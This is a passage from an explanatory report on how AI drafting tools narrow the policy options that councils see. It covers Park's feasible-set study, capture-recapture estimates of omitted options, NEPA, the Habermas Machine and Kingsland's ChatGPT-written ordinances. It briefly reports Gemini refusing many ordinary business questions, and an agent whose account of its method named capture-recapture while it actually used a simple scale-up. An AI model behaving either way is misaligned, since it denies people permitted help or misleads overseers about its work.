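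Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements formally defines this second kind of breadth in *Behavioural feasible set* (2026). Park notes that organizations usually buy models that a vendor has already trained to be safe, honest and harmless, a process known as alignment. Neither the organization nor the user can change that training. The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations they can still get when the organization changes the instructions or the user changes the question.

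Let p₀ be the probability of each recommendation when the question is neutral, and p the probability after someone adds context or pressure. The feasible set contains every p that satisfies

D(p ‖ p₀) ≤ κ

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and κ is the most that the vendor's training allows in that situation. The unit of D is the nat.

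For a choice between two options, Park defines a reversal as the model's usual favorite falling below a probability of one half. If the favorite starts at p₀, reaching one half takes a divergence of

½ ln(0.5 / p₀) + ½ ln(0.5 / (1 − p₀))

At p₀ = 0.90, a reversal is possible only if κ is at least ½ ln(0.556) + ½ ln(5), or about 0.51 nats. This threshold rises to about 1.61 nats at p₀ = 0.99 and 2.76 at 0.999, so it is much harder to reverse the preference of a model that almost always favors one option than of one that usually favors it.

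Park tested this with 20 business decisions in six areas, such as physical safety, honesty and privacy. In one, a food company finds contamination that is within the legal limit but rising, and can either keep producing and monitor it or halt production. Each decision had a cautious option, in line with the vendors' published aims, and one that served a legitimate business goal. The models made each decision 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three pressures toward the business option: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition.

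Two of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, before and after alignment training. The others were the commercial models GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Park left out Google's Gemini because it refused to answer many of the questions.

| Model | Decisions where it favored caution at first | Average probability of caution in those decisions, neutral | Same, under pressure | Recommendations reversed |
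|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment | 10 of 20 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama after alignment | 19 of 20 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1 of 60 |

The two Llama versions are the best evidence, because they differ only in the training that followed the base model. That training made the cautious option the default in nearly every decision, and reversals fell from 67% to 9%. None of the aligned models reversed on physical safety or honesty. On the welfare of third parties, GPT reversed in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%, so an organization's choice of vendor partly determines which recommendations it can get.

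Park concludes that alignment makes models less able to shift, and that better prompting cannot solve the problem. The figures support a weaker claim. Under pressure, the average probability of caution fell by 26 points for GPT, 15 points for Llama before alignment, and 10 points for Llama after alignment, while Claude's hardly moved. Although GPT moved the most, it reversed less often than unaligned Llama because it started at 1.00 instead of 0.58 and had further to fall before reversing.

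The experiment also tried only three short pressures, and Park deliberately kept the prompts simple. A real organization might supply a policy, a legal opinion or the costs of each option. Nobody can observe κ directly, so a model that doesn't reverse under three prompts might still reverse under a fourth. Park found, as the theory predicts, that the aligned Llama reversed less often when its starting preference was stronger. It reversed in two of the four decisions with the lowest thresholds and in none of the nine with the highest. But any model whose preferences shift modestly under pressure would produce the same pattern.

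A second study had the two Llama versions rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight business decisions. After alignment, the share of rankings with shareholders first fell from 69% to 28%, while the share with customers first rose from 8% to 42%. Alignment changed which group most often came first, but the rankings became only slightly less uneven. On Park's scale of imbalance, where equal weights score 0 and a fixed ranking of five groups scores 0.4, the model's score fell from 0.316 to 0.300.

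The formula doesn't establish Park's suggestion that such a model is far from balance. The minimum divergence needed for perfect balance is half the square of the imbalance, or about 0.05 nats, which is a tenth of what it takes to reverse a 90% preference. Because this is only a minimum, balance might still be unachievable, and the study didn't test whether a different prompt could produce it.

An auditor can use the same method on a drafting tool. Suppose the tool recommends the parking charge in 45 of 50 neutral runs. If it recommends the road charge in 27 of 50 runs after officials mention the council's promise to cut traffic, then context can lead it to recommend the road charge. If it still recommends the parking charge in 45 runs, the auditor should try fuller and more realistic context before concluding that context can't do this.

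A narrow range is sometimes desirable. Most people would want a model that will not keep a contaminated production line running, however it is prompted, and Park accepts that vendors restrict models partly to prevent harm. A narrow range is harder to justify for road charges, because reasonable people disagree about them. Park suggests, without testing the idea, that organizations may prefer to hand over the decisions that would divide them, since a model that rules out some options spares them an argument. A council split over road charges could leave the recommendation to a tool that never proposes them, and so avoid voting on them.

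## Excluded alternatives: estimating what was left out

A report can include several very different options and still omit the one the council would have chosen. Measures of breadth use only the options on the list, so an investigator needs a second list from somebody else to find the missing ones.

### Rival option sets

The investigator can build that list in five steps:

1. Give the drafter's original request and background file to at least two other groups or AI models. None of them sees the drafter's list or any other group's list.
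2. Ask each to write down every measure that the council could reasonably consider.
3. Have someone who doesn't know which list an entry came from merge the duplicates, so that "road toll" and "charge for driving into the center" count once.
4. Have a panel strike out measures that are unlawful or infeasible, and record its reason for each.
5. Treat the remaining measures as the reference set, and calculate coverage, the share of them that appeared on the ratifier's list.

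The groups work separately because discussion can also hide options. *Uncovering hidden profiles* describes a well-known failure in which each team member holds a clue to the best solution but the team never combines the clues.

Suppose two groups study the jammed main street. After merging and the panel's check, one group's list has 12 measures and the other's has 10, with 6 on both. The reference set therefore has 16 measures. The planning officer's report offered three of them, so its coverage is 3/16, or about 19%.

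A low figure isn't a fault in itself, because no report with three measures could score higher, and a council could hardly consider all 16 in an evening. Coverage is more useful for comparing reports of the same length. An investigator can also count the kinds of measure a report covers. If the 16 fall into four kinds (making more room for cars, making driving more expensive, improving other transport and moving trips to other hours), the officer's one-way system, roundabout and parking charges cover two of the four. The list of missing measures is often more useful than either figure, since the council can ask the officer about each one.

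The panel is the weakest part of the procedure. Its members decide what counts as reasonable, so the old objection to reference sets applies to them, and they can suppress an option themselves. A panel of shopkeepers might call the road charge infeasible because they dislike it. The investigator can limit this by letting the panel remove a measure only if the council lacks the legal power, money or land for it, and by publishing what the panel removed.

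### The options that nobody listed

The two groups may both have missed something. Biologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake. This method is capture-recapture, and the simplest estimate is

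N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of individuals in both.

Here the first group found 6 of the second group's 10 measures, or 60%. If its 12 measures are also 60% of all the measures, the total is 20. The groups listed 16 between them, so about 4 are missing from both lists. Coverage against the estimated total is 3/20, or 15%.

Researchers use the method where no single record is complete. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) applies a modern version to deaths in the Gaza conflict. The simple formula works only if both lists sample the same fixed population, which here means that both groups must answer the same question. Researchers must also match entries correctly across the lists. A measure's presence on one list must not make it more likely to be on the other, and every measure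 must be equally easy to find.

Options for a town are likely to break the last two conditions. The overlap determines the estimate, as these figures for lists of 12 and 10 show:

| Measures on both lists | Measures seen | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 13 | 13.3 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

Suppose the true total is 20, but both groups trained at the same school and share 9 measures. The estimate is about 13, so the investigator will conclude that almost nothing is missing, although 7 measures are. When groups think alike, the estimate also looks more precise than it is. A standard formula gives a 95% range from the 16 measures already seen up to about 25 when the groups share 6, but only from 13 to about 15 when they share 9.

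Groups chosen for their differences produce the opposite error. If an engineer lists only ways to add road space and a planner lists only ways to cut trips, their lists may have no options in common, and the formula then divides by zero.

Even when groups work independently, the estimated total will be too low if some measures are easier to think of than others. Suppose 10 of the 20 measures are obvious and 10 are obscure, and each group has a 90% chance of listing each obvious measure and a 20% chance of listing each obscure one. Each group will list about 11 measures and the two will share about 8.5, which gives an estimate of about 14. *Maximum likelihood abundance estimation from capture-recapture data* (2025) notes that such differences almost always exist in studies of animals and people, and that ignoring them can seriously bias the result. A low estimate of missing options from rival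 option sets is therefore only weak evidence that few are missing. A high estimate is a better reason to keep looking, provided that someone has checked the matching. If the person merging the lists fails to recognize two of the six shared measures, the estimate rises from 20 to 30.

The method also estimates how many measures are missing without identifying them. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) describes a naive estimate that assumes the missed events killed as many people on average as the recorded ones. It would be risky to assume that unlisted policies resemble listed ones in the same way, because a measure may have been left out because it is eccentric or because it would harm every group that wrote a list.

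### Sampling one model many times

A language model can produce hundreds of lists of options in an afternoon, so older statistical methods for studying unseen species are useful here. Species that appear only once in a sample suggest that others have not been seen yet. Fisher, Corbet and Williams used counts of rarely seen species to learn about the part of an animal population that collectors had missed. Efron and Thisted later treated Shakespeare's known writings as a sample and his words as species, as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts.

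Suppose an investigator asks a chatbot 50 times for its single best measure for the main street. It recommends parking charges 30 times, the one-way system 10 times, a bus lane 5 times, a bypass twice, and three other measures once each. Two estimates follow from the rare answers:

- **Good-Turing** estimates the missing mass, the probability that the next answer will be new. It divides the number of measures seen once (f₁) by the number of answers: 3/50, or 6%.
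- **Chao's estimator** gives the number of measures still unseen. It divides the square of f₁ by twice the number of measures seen exactly twice (f₂): 3²/(2 × 1), or 4.5.

The chatbot has recommended seven measures and would probably recommend four or five others, each about once in 75 answers. An official who asks two or three times will almost never see those others.

Several recent papers apply these estimators to language models. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) defines the missing mass as the chance that the next generation expresses an unseen species, and describes the Good-Toulmin estimator, which predicts how many new species further sampling would find. *SENECA* (2026) simulates estimates of missing mass from only ten draws and tests methods for detecting a model's wrong answers on six question-answering datasets. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the Good-Turing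 idea to facts in training data, cites a general bound on the estimator's error. With 95% confidence, that bound limits the error to about 36 percentage points for 200 samples, and it takes about 10,000 samples to reduce the limit to 5. The error is usually much smaller, but 50 answers are too few to tell whether the true chance of something new is 3% or 12%.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) comes closest to the investigator's task. For each of five benchmarks, it collected 60 units of text in each of three independent rounds and sorted them into species by how many words they shared. With a loose standard for counting two units as the same, Chao's method estimated a total of about 191 species for HoVer and about 550 for IFBench. The paper treats its missing-mass curves as upper bounds because sorting by shared words counts paraphrases as separate species. Each unrecognized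 paraphrase looks like a species seen once, which inflates the estimate. Investigators should therefore sort a chatbot's answers by policy, as they would when measuring breadth.

Sampling one model more often only improves the estimate of what that model would eventually propose under that request. If the model would never suggest staggered school hours, that option isn't in the population being sampled, and ten thousand samples can bring the estimated missing mass to zero without revealing it. An investigator can learn how much of the model's range an official saw, but needs another source to find options outside that range.

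An AI agent used to investigate omissions may name the right method without applying it. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that had to estimate how many unique, high-value documents a set of sources held. The agent was instructed to use capture-recapture on the overlap between sources, because duplicates would inflate a simple count. It mentioned capture-recapture in its work, but instead sampled about thirty documents from each source and scaled up the results, even though it had already downloaded the digital fingerprints that would have shown the overlap. Correcting this improved the estimate but used more of the agent's budget. Anyone who receives an AI-written audit of omissions should therefore ask for the lists and their overlap, and redo the capture-recapture calculation.

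### Who should write the rival lists

Other AI models are the easiest source of rival lists to obtain but probably the least independent, since different models often give similar answers to the same question. Adding a third source can reveal this dependence. Suppose Model A lists 12 measures and Model B lists 10, with 9 in common, which gives an estimated total of 13. A group of residents then lists 10 measures, 5 of which are on A's list and 4 on B's. Pairing the residents with A gives an estimate of 24, and pairing them with B gives 25. The models' lists evidently overlap for reasons other than having found nearly every measure. The investigator should merge them into a single source with 13 measures. If the residents' list shares 6 of those, the estimate is about 22, of which 17 appear on at least one list.

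Experts know measures that other people haven't heard of, and can tell which would work. But experts from one profession learn from the same manuals, so five traffic engineers may suggest few measures that one would miss. An engineer, a bus operator and a school administrator will give a more useful pool, though the formula will probably overstate the total number of measures if their specialties hardly overlap.

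People who live with the problem know different things. A parent may know that the street jams only when two schools finish at the same time. Residents may also list measures that officials avoid because of how the council is likely to react. Residents seldom know the technical options, and those who volunteer may not be typical, so an investigator should recruit some people who have never attended a meeting. Residents and experts who consult a chatbot before writing their lists lose much of their independence from the models. The investigator can reduce this problem by having them write in a supervised session.

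Old council minutes, rejected grant applications, responses to earlier consultations and other towns' plans contain options that people proposed before the current AI drafter existed, so it can't have influenced them. These archives are especially good for finding measures that someone once wanted and the council dropped. They won't contain new ideas, and they leave out whatever earlier officials also kept off the agenda. A model trained on these documents may have learned the same options, so an archive is most independent of an AI drafter when its papers were never online.

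A practical combination is one model that the drafter didn't use, one mixed group of experts, one group of affected people and an archive search. The four sources won't satisfy the formula's assumptions exactly, but their errors will probably go in different directions.

### Testing whether an omission mattered

Only some of the missing options would have changed the decision. Investigators can find out which by adding an omitted option to the reports of randomly selected readers.

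Suppose 200 councilors from other towns agree to read the report on the main street and choose a measure. Half receive the officer's three measures, and half receive the same three plus a bus lane:

| Measure | Original report | Report with the bus lane |
|---|---|---|
| Higher parking charges | 52 | 30 |
| One-way system | 30 | 24 |
| Roundabout | 18 | 12 |
| Bus lane | not shown | 34 |

When the report includes the bus lane, 34% of readers choose it (95% confidence interval about 25% to 43%), mostly in place of the parking charges. Because readers were randomly assigned to reports, systematic differences between the readers don't explain the shift. If only 2 of 100 readers had chosen the bus lane, the officer's omission would have had little effect on the choices.

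The inserted option should be presented in the same format and detail as the others. If it gets a full page with a photograph while the others get a paragraph, the difference in presentation will skew the results. A third group could receive an ordinary fourth option, such as retimed traffic signals, to show how many people choose an option merely because it is new. Investigators should also shuffle the order of the options, since readers may favor whichever comes first.

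Randomizing members within one council is difficult because they talk to each other and vote together. An investigator could instead randomize reports, adding an omitted option to 20 of 40 over a year. But the council would then make 20 real decisions without options the investigator knew about. Using councilors from elsewhere avoids this problem, though they don't answer to the town's voters and may choose more freely than the real council would.

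The test measures what the ratifiers want. Suppose the road charge wins only 3 of 100 choices among councilors but 35 of 100 among residents. Its omission probably didn't change the vote, but it hid the kind of disagreement between council and town that Bachrach and Baratz had in mind. Running the test with both groups helps distinguish omissions that change the vote from omissions that hide a disagreement. The test can't be run for the four measures that capture-recapture suggests nobody listed.

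### A legal duty to consider alternatives

Since the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) took effect in 1970, US federal agencies have had to describe alternatives before taking major actions that would significantly affect the environment. The responsible official must cover "a reasonable range of alternatives" (quoted in Bipartisan Policy Center, *SPEED Act NEPA Redlines post amendments*, 2025) and analyze what would happen if the agency did not act. This puts the reversion point in writing, where opponents can dispute it. The Oregon voters who misjudged their school districts' fallback had no comparable analysis.

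NEPA requires a thorough analysis before an agency decides, as the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* explains, but it doesn't oblige the agency to choose the least harmful alternative. Information about alternatives has still affected many agency decisions, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Agencies Narrowed NEPA Requirements* (2026).

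The duty has become much narrower since 2025. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, had issued regulations under NEPA since 1978. It revoked them in an interim rule in February 2025 and finalized the removal in January 2026, according to the Harvard program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. In May 2025, the Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* gave agencies more discretion over their analyses and limited what courts may review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025). The Department of the Interior then rescinded over 80% of its own NEPA regulations in February 2026 and moved its policies into a handbook, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*.

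Congress went further that year with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed in December (CBS News, *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*). Besides the no-action alternative, the lead agency now considers only alternatives that meet both the project's purpose and need and the sponsor's goals, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *BAAJA Delivers Long-Awaited Federal Permit Reform* (2026). The National Law Review's earlier analysis of the bill, *Senate Permitting Reform Would Reshape NEPA Review*, interpreted the provision the same way.

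The party that wants the project therefore helps to define the reference set. Suppose a developer applies for federal approval of a bypass and states its goal as a new road around the town. A bus lane and a road charge don't meet that goal, so the agency can leave them out. It can then consider only five routes for the bypass, plus no action, and its coverage will be complete under the law. How much the rule narrows reviews will depend on how specifically agencies let sponsors state their goals. Sponsors may also gain influence over the drafting. According to the National Law Review article, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in July 2026 to let applicants take a larger part in preparing environmental documents.

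The act also weakens the penalty for omissions. Courts must give agencies substantial deference on the scope and contents of their documents. If a court still finds a violation, the approval generally stands while the agency has up to 180 days to correct the analysis. If the agency invited comments, a challenger must generally have raised the issue in a detailed comment, so an alternative that nobody thought of during the comment period usually can't support a later challenge. Anyone who plans to challenge a federal project with rival lists of alternatives therefore has to write them before the comment period closes.

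### Devil's advocates and rival plans

Organizations can also build opposition into the discussion. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks the favored plan. In dialectical inquiry, someone constructs a rival plan from opposing assumptions, and the group debates the two. Both techniques test a plan, but only dialectical inquiry is sure to add an option. A devil's advocate might warn the council that higher parking charges will push cars into side streets. Someone using dialectical inquiry would reverse the officer's assumption that the street must carry as many cars as it does now, and propose a bus lane.

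Experiments support using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past research found groups performed better with either technique than with unopposed expert advice. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a review by Schwenk in which people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. However, their own meta-analysis found that teams with more conflict over their work tended to perform worse. This correlation doesn't directly contradict the experiments, since some teams may have argued because the work was going badly, but it suggests that the benefit depends on organizing the disagreement.

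Researchers have found it harder to say which technique is better. Cosier compared them at three levels of goal difficulty and in three decision contexts and found no significant difference overall, although the order of the contexts mattered. Schweiger and Finger (1984) also found signs that the order of presentation affected results, and questioned whether earlier studies had implemented the two techniques properly.

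In much of that comparative research, people learned to predict an outcome from several cues. The task has a correct answer, so researchers can score performance precisely, but participants don't have to discover a missing option. The studies are therefore better evidence that opposition improves judgment about a given plan than that it adds options to an agenda.

An AI model can play devil's advocate at almost no cost, and a council could require a critique with every draft. But if the same model writes both, it will probably criticize the parking charge without mentioning school hours, which it never considered. De Dreu and Weingart also cite a 2002 experiment in which teams made better decisions when their members' preferences really differed before the discussion. Rival lists written by people who disagree come closer to that condition than critiques written on instruction.

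### The Habermas Machine

The options discussed so far have been policies. AI systems also write statements that groups of people vote on, and these can leave out some views too.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on the best-known of these systems, the Habermas Machine, in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach understanding through discussion. They fine-tuned Chinchilla, one of DeepMind's language models, to act as a mediator, and tested it with 5,734 UK residents in April and May 2023, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). The process works like this:

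1. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question.
2. One model writes several candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a statement.
5. Members write critiques, and the system uses them to produce revised statements.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, which also scored lower on quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups were less divided after the process. It also reports that the AI's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and that after the critiques the system tended to give minorities more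 than their share.

The critique round therefore safeguards only views that someone in the group holds. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the system does not inform participants and only helps already informed people find common ground. If nobody in the group has heard of staggered school hours, the statement won't recommend them unless the model happens to bring them up.

Selecting for agreement can also remove a view that several members hold. Suppose five residents rank three candidate statements, one supporting a bus lane, one supporting a road charge and one vaguely calling for "less traffic". Two rank the bus lane first and the road charge last, two rank them the other way around, and the fifth puts "less traffic" first. In a vote between any two candidates, "less traffic" wins 3-2 against either policy. A councilor who reads only the winning statement will not learn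 that four of the five residents preferred a specific policy. This example is invented, and the original study's results on minority views suggest that the system often does better. But it shows why the council should receive the losing candidates and the original opinions together with the winning statement.

Later critics have objected to the aim itself. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes them, Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to be steered toward consensus, and Palomo Hernández argues that the choices of training data, target and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Whoever makes those choices has agenda control over every group that uses the system, even though group members can criticize the results.

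### Generative social choice

*Generative Social Choice* (2023) produces a short list of statements, called a slate, rather than a single statement, and guarantees something about whom the slate represents. A language model writes statements that a given set of people would support and predicts how strongly a person would agree with any statement. The process looks for a statement with strong support from a large enough group, adds it to the slate, sets aside the people that statement represents, and repeats the search among the rest.

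If the slate has *k* statements and there are *n* participants, a group needs *n/k* members to claim one. With 100 residents and four statements, that is 25 people. The guarantee, which the paper calls balanced justified representation, assigns each resident to a statement, in groups of equal size. Under this assignment, no omitted statement can have 25 residents who would all support it at some level of agreement and who each support their assigned statement less than that.

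This definition specifies precisely which excluded alternatives matter, and nobody has to write a reference set to apply it because it compares the slate with every statement that could exist. In a trial on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by a slate of five statements.

The slate design also counters vagueness. The paper rejects counting people as represented when several statements each capture part of their view, because this would lead to slates of vague, inoffensive statements. Under the rule it adopts, a slate of two policies could include one for each pair of residents in the earlier example, with the fifth resident assigned to one of them.

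Small groups are not guaranteed a statement on the slate. If 4% of residents want rent control, the slate would need 25 statements before they could claim one. The 2025 follow-up, also titled *Generative Social Choice*, eases this by assigning each statement a weight, such as its length, and limiting the total weight. A statement's weight determines how many people must support it. With 100 residents and a 200-word limit, a 50-word statement needs 25 supporters, and a 20-word one needs 10.

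The follow-up also calculates how much the guarantee weakens when the language model makes mistakes. Prediction errors widen the gap in agreement that the slate may leave, and failing to find the best-supported statement raises the minimum size of group that the guarantee protects. If the model's statements attract only 80% of the supporters that the best possible statement would, that minimum rises from 25 to 32. The guarantee therefore covers unwritten statements only as far as the model is able to write them. If the model overlooks school hours, its search will miss a statement that 40 residents would have welcomed, and the participants can't report the loss because they never saw the statement. An auditor could test for this with the methods above, by asking other sources for statements and checking whether any of them would win over 25 people.

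Both systems also depend on who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which learning that AI would mediate a discussion made some groups markedly less willing to accept it. If those people stay away, their views will be missing before any model writes anything. Others lack the time, since participants must read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf to remove that burden. This could bring in views that are now absent, but a representative can also leave things out, and a busy resident who has delegated the work is unlikely to check.

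## Provenance: tracing where adopted options came from

Rival lists help an investigator find what a drafter left out. They can also start from what a council adopted and trace its provenance, the recorded or reconstructed origin of each issue, idea or wording.

Towns often lose track of where their rules came from, even when AI isn't involved. *Can You Guess the AI-Generated Parking Mandate?* (Gould, 2025) describes city staff in the Pacific Northwest who enforce old parking requirements that often nobody can explain any more. Earlier officials frequently copied the numbers from another city or averaged a few studies. In Washington state, one town could require nine or twelve times as many spaces as another for the same type of building.

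### Issue, idea and wording

A rule in an ordinance has at least three origins. Somebody raised the issue, somebody supplied the idea for dealing with it, and somebody wrote the words. On the jammed main street, a parent might complain about traffic at the school gates, a bus operator might propose staggered school hours, and a chatbot might write the clause. The AI would have written the whole clause but had no part in choosing the policy. But if the planning officer got the idea from a chatbot and wrote the clause by hand, a search for AI wording would miss the chatbot's contribution.

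An investigator can calculate the AI's share separately for issues, ideas and wording:

share = a / N

Of N adopted provisions, a are known to have begun with the AI. If the records don't show where another u began, the share that began with the AI lies between a/N and (a + u)/N.

In a hypothetical ordinance with 40 provisions, AI wrote 36 of them, supplied the idea for 10 and raised the issue behind 2. The source of the idea is unknown for another 6. AI's share is therefore 90% of the wording, 5% of the issues and between 25% and 40% of the ideas. A news report that AI wrote 90% of the law would be correct, but its readers would still know little about who decided what the law does.

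The figures also depend on how the investigator divides the text into provisions, since a fee and a page of definitions might each count as one. Publishing the list of provisions lets other people recount.

### Kingsland's data center ordinance

Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000, has a data center ordinance that ChatGPT mostly wrote. Lee Spell, the city manager, had heard talk of a data center, and the city had no building standards for one. He found regulations proposed in DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta. On December 23, 2025, he told ChatGPT to rewrite them as a new ordinance for Kingsland, and a draft appeared in under a minute, Transformer reported. The council adopted the ordinance on March 9.

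Spell therefore raised the issue, prompted by local rumor. Transformer lists the water and noise standards among the parts that ChatGPT wrote and edited. However, Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* traces two of those standards to the DeKalb draft. These are the requirement for closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water, and the noise limit of 65 decibels by day and 55 at night. The two accounts are consistent if Transformer is describing the wording and Tom's Hardware is describing the rules. People in DeKalb County had already chosen those rules, so an investigator who looked only at the wording of Kingsland's ordinance would wrongly credit the AI with them.

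Another provision is harder to classify. The ordinance let the city manager approve an alternative to closed-loop cooling if an engineer certified that it saved as much water. Kingsland usually gives that kind of power to its Planning Commission or the council. ChatGPT may have substituted "city manager" for whichever official the DeKalb draft named, or Spell may have asked for the power, or he may not have noticed it. Comparing the DeKalb draft with ChatGPT's first output and Spell's later prompts should settle the question. The answer matters because Spell ran the drafting session and gained authority from the text.

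The ordinance also mentioned a Heavy Industrial zoning district, which Kingsland's code reportedly doesn't have. Such mistakes can help trace a text's source, much as scholars use shared errors to work out which manuscript a scribe copied. A nonexistent district suggests that the text came from somewhere else. The evidence is weak here, though, because many cities have such a district and ChatGPT could have added it unprompted.

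Eleven days after the vote, businessman Kirk Tovey applied to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centers. In April, Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, a local conservation group, told Spell that the council had skipped the public hearing that Georgia law requires before a zoning decision. Spell told Transformer that the law may not have required one, since the ordinance didn't explicitly amend the zoning code. The city then issued an apology, which ChatGPT had also drafted. According to News4Jax's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules*, the city apologized for an "unintentional procedural oversight" and proposed a 90-day suspension.

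On May 11, the council went further than the proposal, rescinding the ordinance 4-0 and adopting a 365-day moratorium on data center applications. In April, most of Kingsland's data center rules were in ChatGPT's wording, but by mid-May those rules were gone, so any count of AI-worded provisions needs a date.

### Saying yes to the chatbot's offers

Kingsland's backflow ordinance shows ideas moving in the other direction. Backflow is water that runs the wrong way through a pipe and can contaminate the drinking supply. In October 2025, Spell sent ChatGPT a one-sentence request for an ordinance. ChatGPT wrote one and offered a fuller version, and he replied "yes" 40 seconds later. He also said yes to a resolution setting fees and to an implementation guide. The session took three minutes, according to *El pueblo de EEUU al que gobierna ChatGPT*, an account of Transformer's reporting in Uruguay's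 El País. Two weeks later, the council approved the package almost word for word.

The package included a $50 inspection fee and a $25 annual fee to register each device. Brian Gaddy, the city's water superintendent, didn't recognize the $50 fee. He said the annual charge was a mistake, because owners were supposed to pay it once. Over ten years, the owner of one device would pay $250 instead of $25.

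The inspection fee therefore appears to have begun with ChatGPT as an issue, an idea and a piece of wording. Somebody at the city evidently had a registration fee in mind, but ChatGPT seems to have added the idea of charging it every year. Spell's "yes" made him responsible for both fees, since he chose to send them to the council, but it does not show that he thought of them. He could have been planning an inspection fee already, and an earlier email or draft fee schedule would be evidence of that.

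When shown evidence that ChatGPT had produced entire ordinances, Spell answered that "every single ordinance does get human review." This seems true here, because Gaddy said he had read the ordinance before it went to the council. But the fees were apparently in the accompanying resolution, which he may not have seen. Review can also mean anything from a close reading to a glance, as the evidence on approval rates and review times showed.

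ChatGPT drafted Kingsland's Title VI policy, which implements a federal ban on discrimination in federally funded programs, from a one-line prompt in November 2025. The council adopted it 4-0 four days later with only the contact details changed, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). ChatGPT supplied nearly all the words, but the issue came from federal law. The origin of the ideas is less clear. Federal requirements determine much of such a policy, but a city can choose some details, such as who handles complaints.

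In other cases even Spell couldn't account for a choice. An ordinance required tiny houses to be at least 500 feet from existing single-family subdivisions, and he couldn't remember whether he or ChatGPT had picked the distance. When Hsieh, the reporter, asked him to explain a decision in a resolution that suspended apartment construction, Spell said he would have to ask GPT.

Here are six of the provisions at each level:

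| Provision | Who raised the issue | Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop cooling | Spell | DeKalb County | ChatGPT or DeKalb |
| Noise limits | Spell | DeKalb County | ChatGPT or DeKalb |
| $50 inspection fee | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
| $25 annual registration fee | Unclear | ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
| Title VI policy | Spell, because of federal law | Unclear | ChatGPT |
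| Tiny-house distance | Unclear | Unclear | ChatGPT |

ChatGPT's share is between 67% and 100% of the wording, between 33% and 67% of the ideas, and between 17% and 50% of the issues. Reporters chose these provisions because they were striking, so the figures can't be generalized to the rest of the city code. A random sample of the ordinances that Kingsland adopted after Spell began using ChatGPT in November 2023 would be much better, and the exported sessions make it possible.

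### One full export from more than 120 governments

Hsieh's requests to more than 120 local governments produced one complete history, Kingsland's. It is good evidence that a local government can let a chatbot draft laws freely, but the replies are consistent with almost any number of those governments, from one to all of them, having done so to the same extent.

The selection bias could run in either direction. Officials with embarrassing logs have more reason to refuse to release them, so Kingsland would look worse than the average respondent but not necessarily worse than the average government. But Spell may have used ChatGPT far more than most city managers do. He also had a free account, which limited the models available to him, so a city that pays for a stronger model might get fewer mistakes and accept even more of the model's suggestions.

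Logs from two Washington cities have a different gap, because they include none from elected officials. Two news organizations requested two years of ChatGPT logs from nearly a dozen cities for *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025), and Bellingham and Everett replied fastest and most fully. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, said that she had used ChatGPT and Claude in her job but hadn't logged in, so the chats weren't saved. An investigator relying on these logs would learn more about junior staff than about the people with the most say over the agenda.

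Even a complete log needs to be compared with the final document. About half the sentences in one of Lund's letters, which supported a grant for the Lummi Nation, fully or partly matched ChatGPT's output, while a speech by Everett's mayor was only vaguely similar to the chatbot's draft. Everett's logs also include a request from a staff member who uploaded a draft ordinance on tenant protections and asked ChatGPT which policy questions the city should consider. If the city took up a question from the reply, that question came from the AI, even if staff wrote all the text that followed.

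### Matching the text of laws

When no log exists, an investigator can compare the adopted text with possible sources, a method called text reuse. Few bills in the US Congress become law, but those that do often carry language from other bills. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (2015), John Wilkerson, David Smith and Nicholas Stramp used software to find passages from earlier bills in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health care reform.

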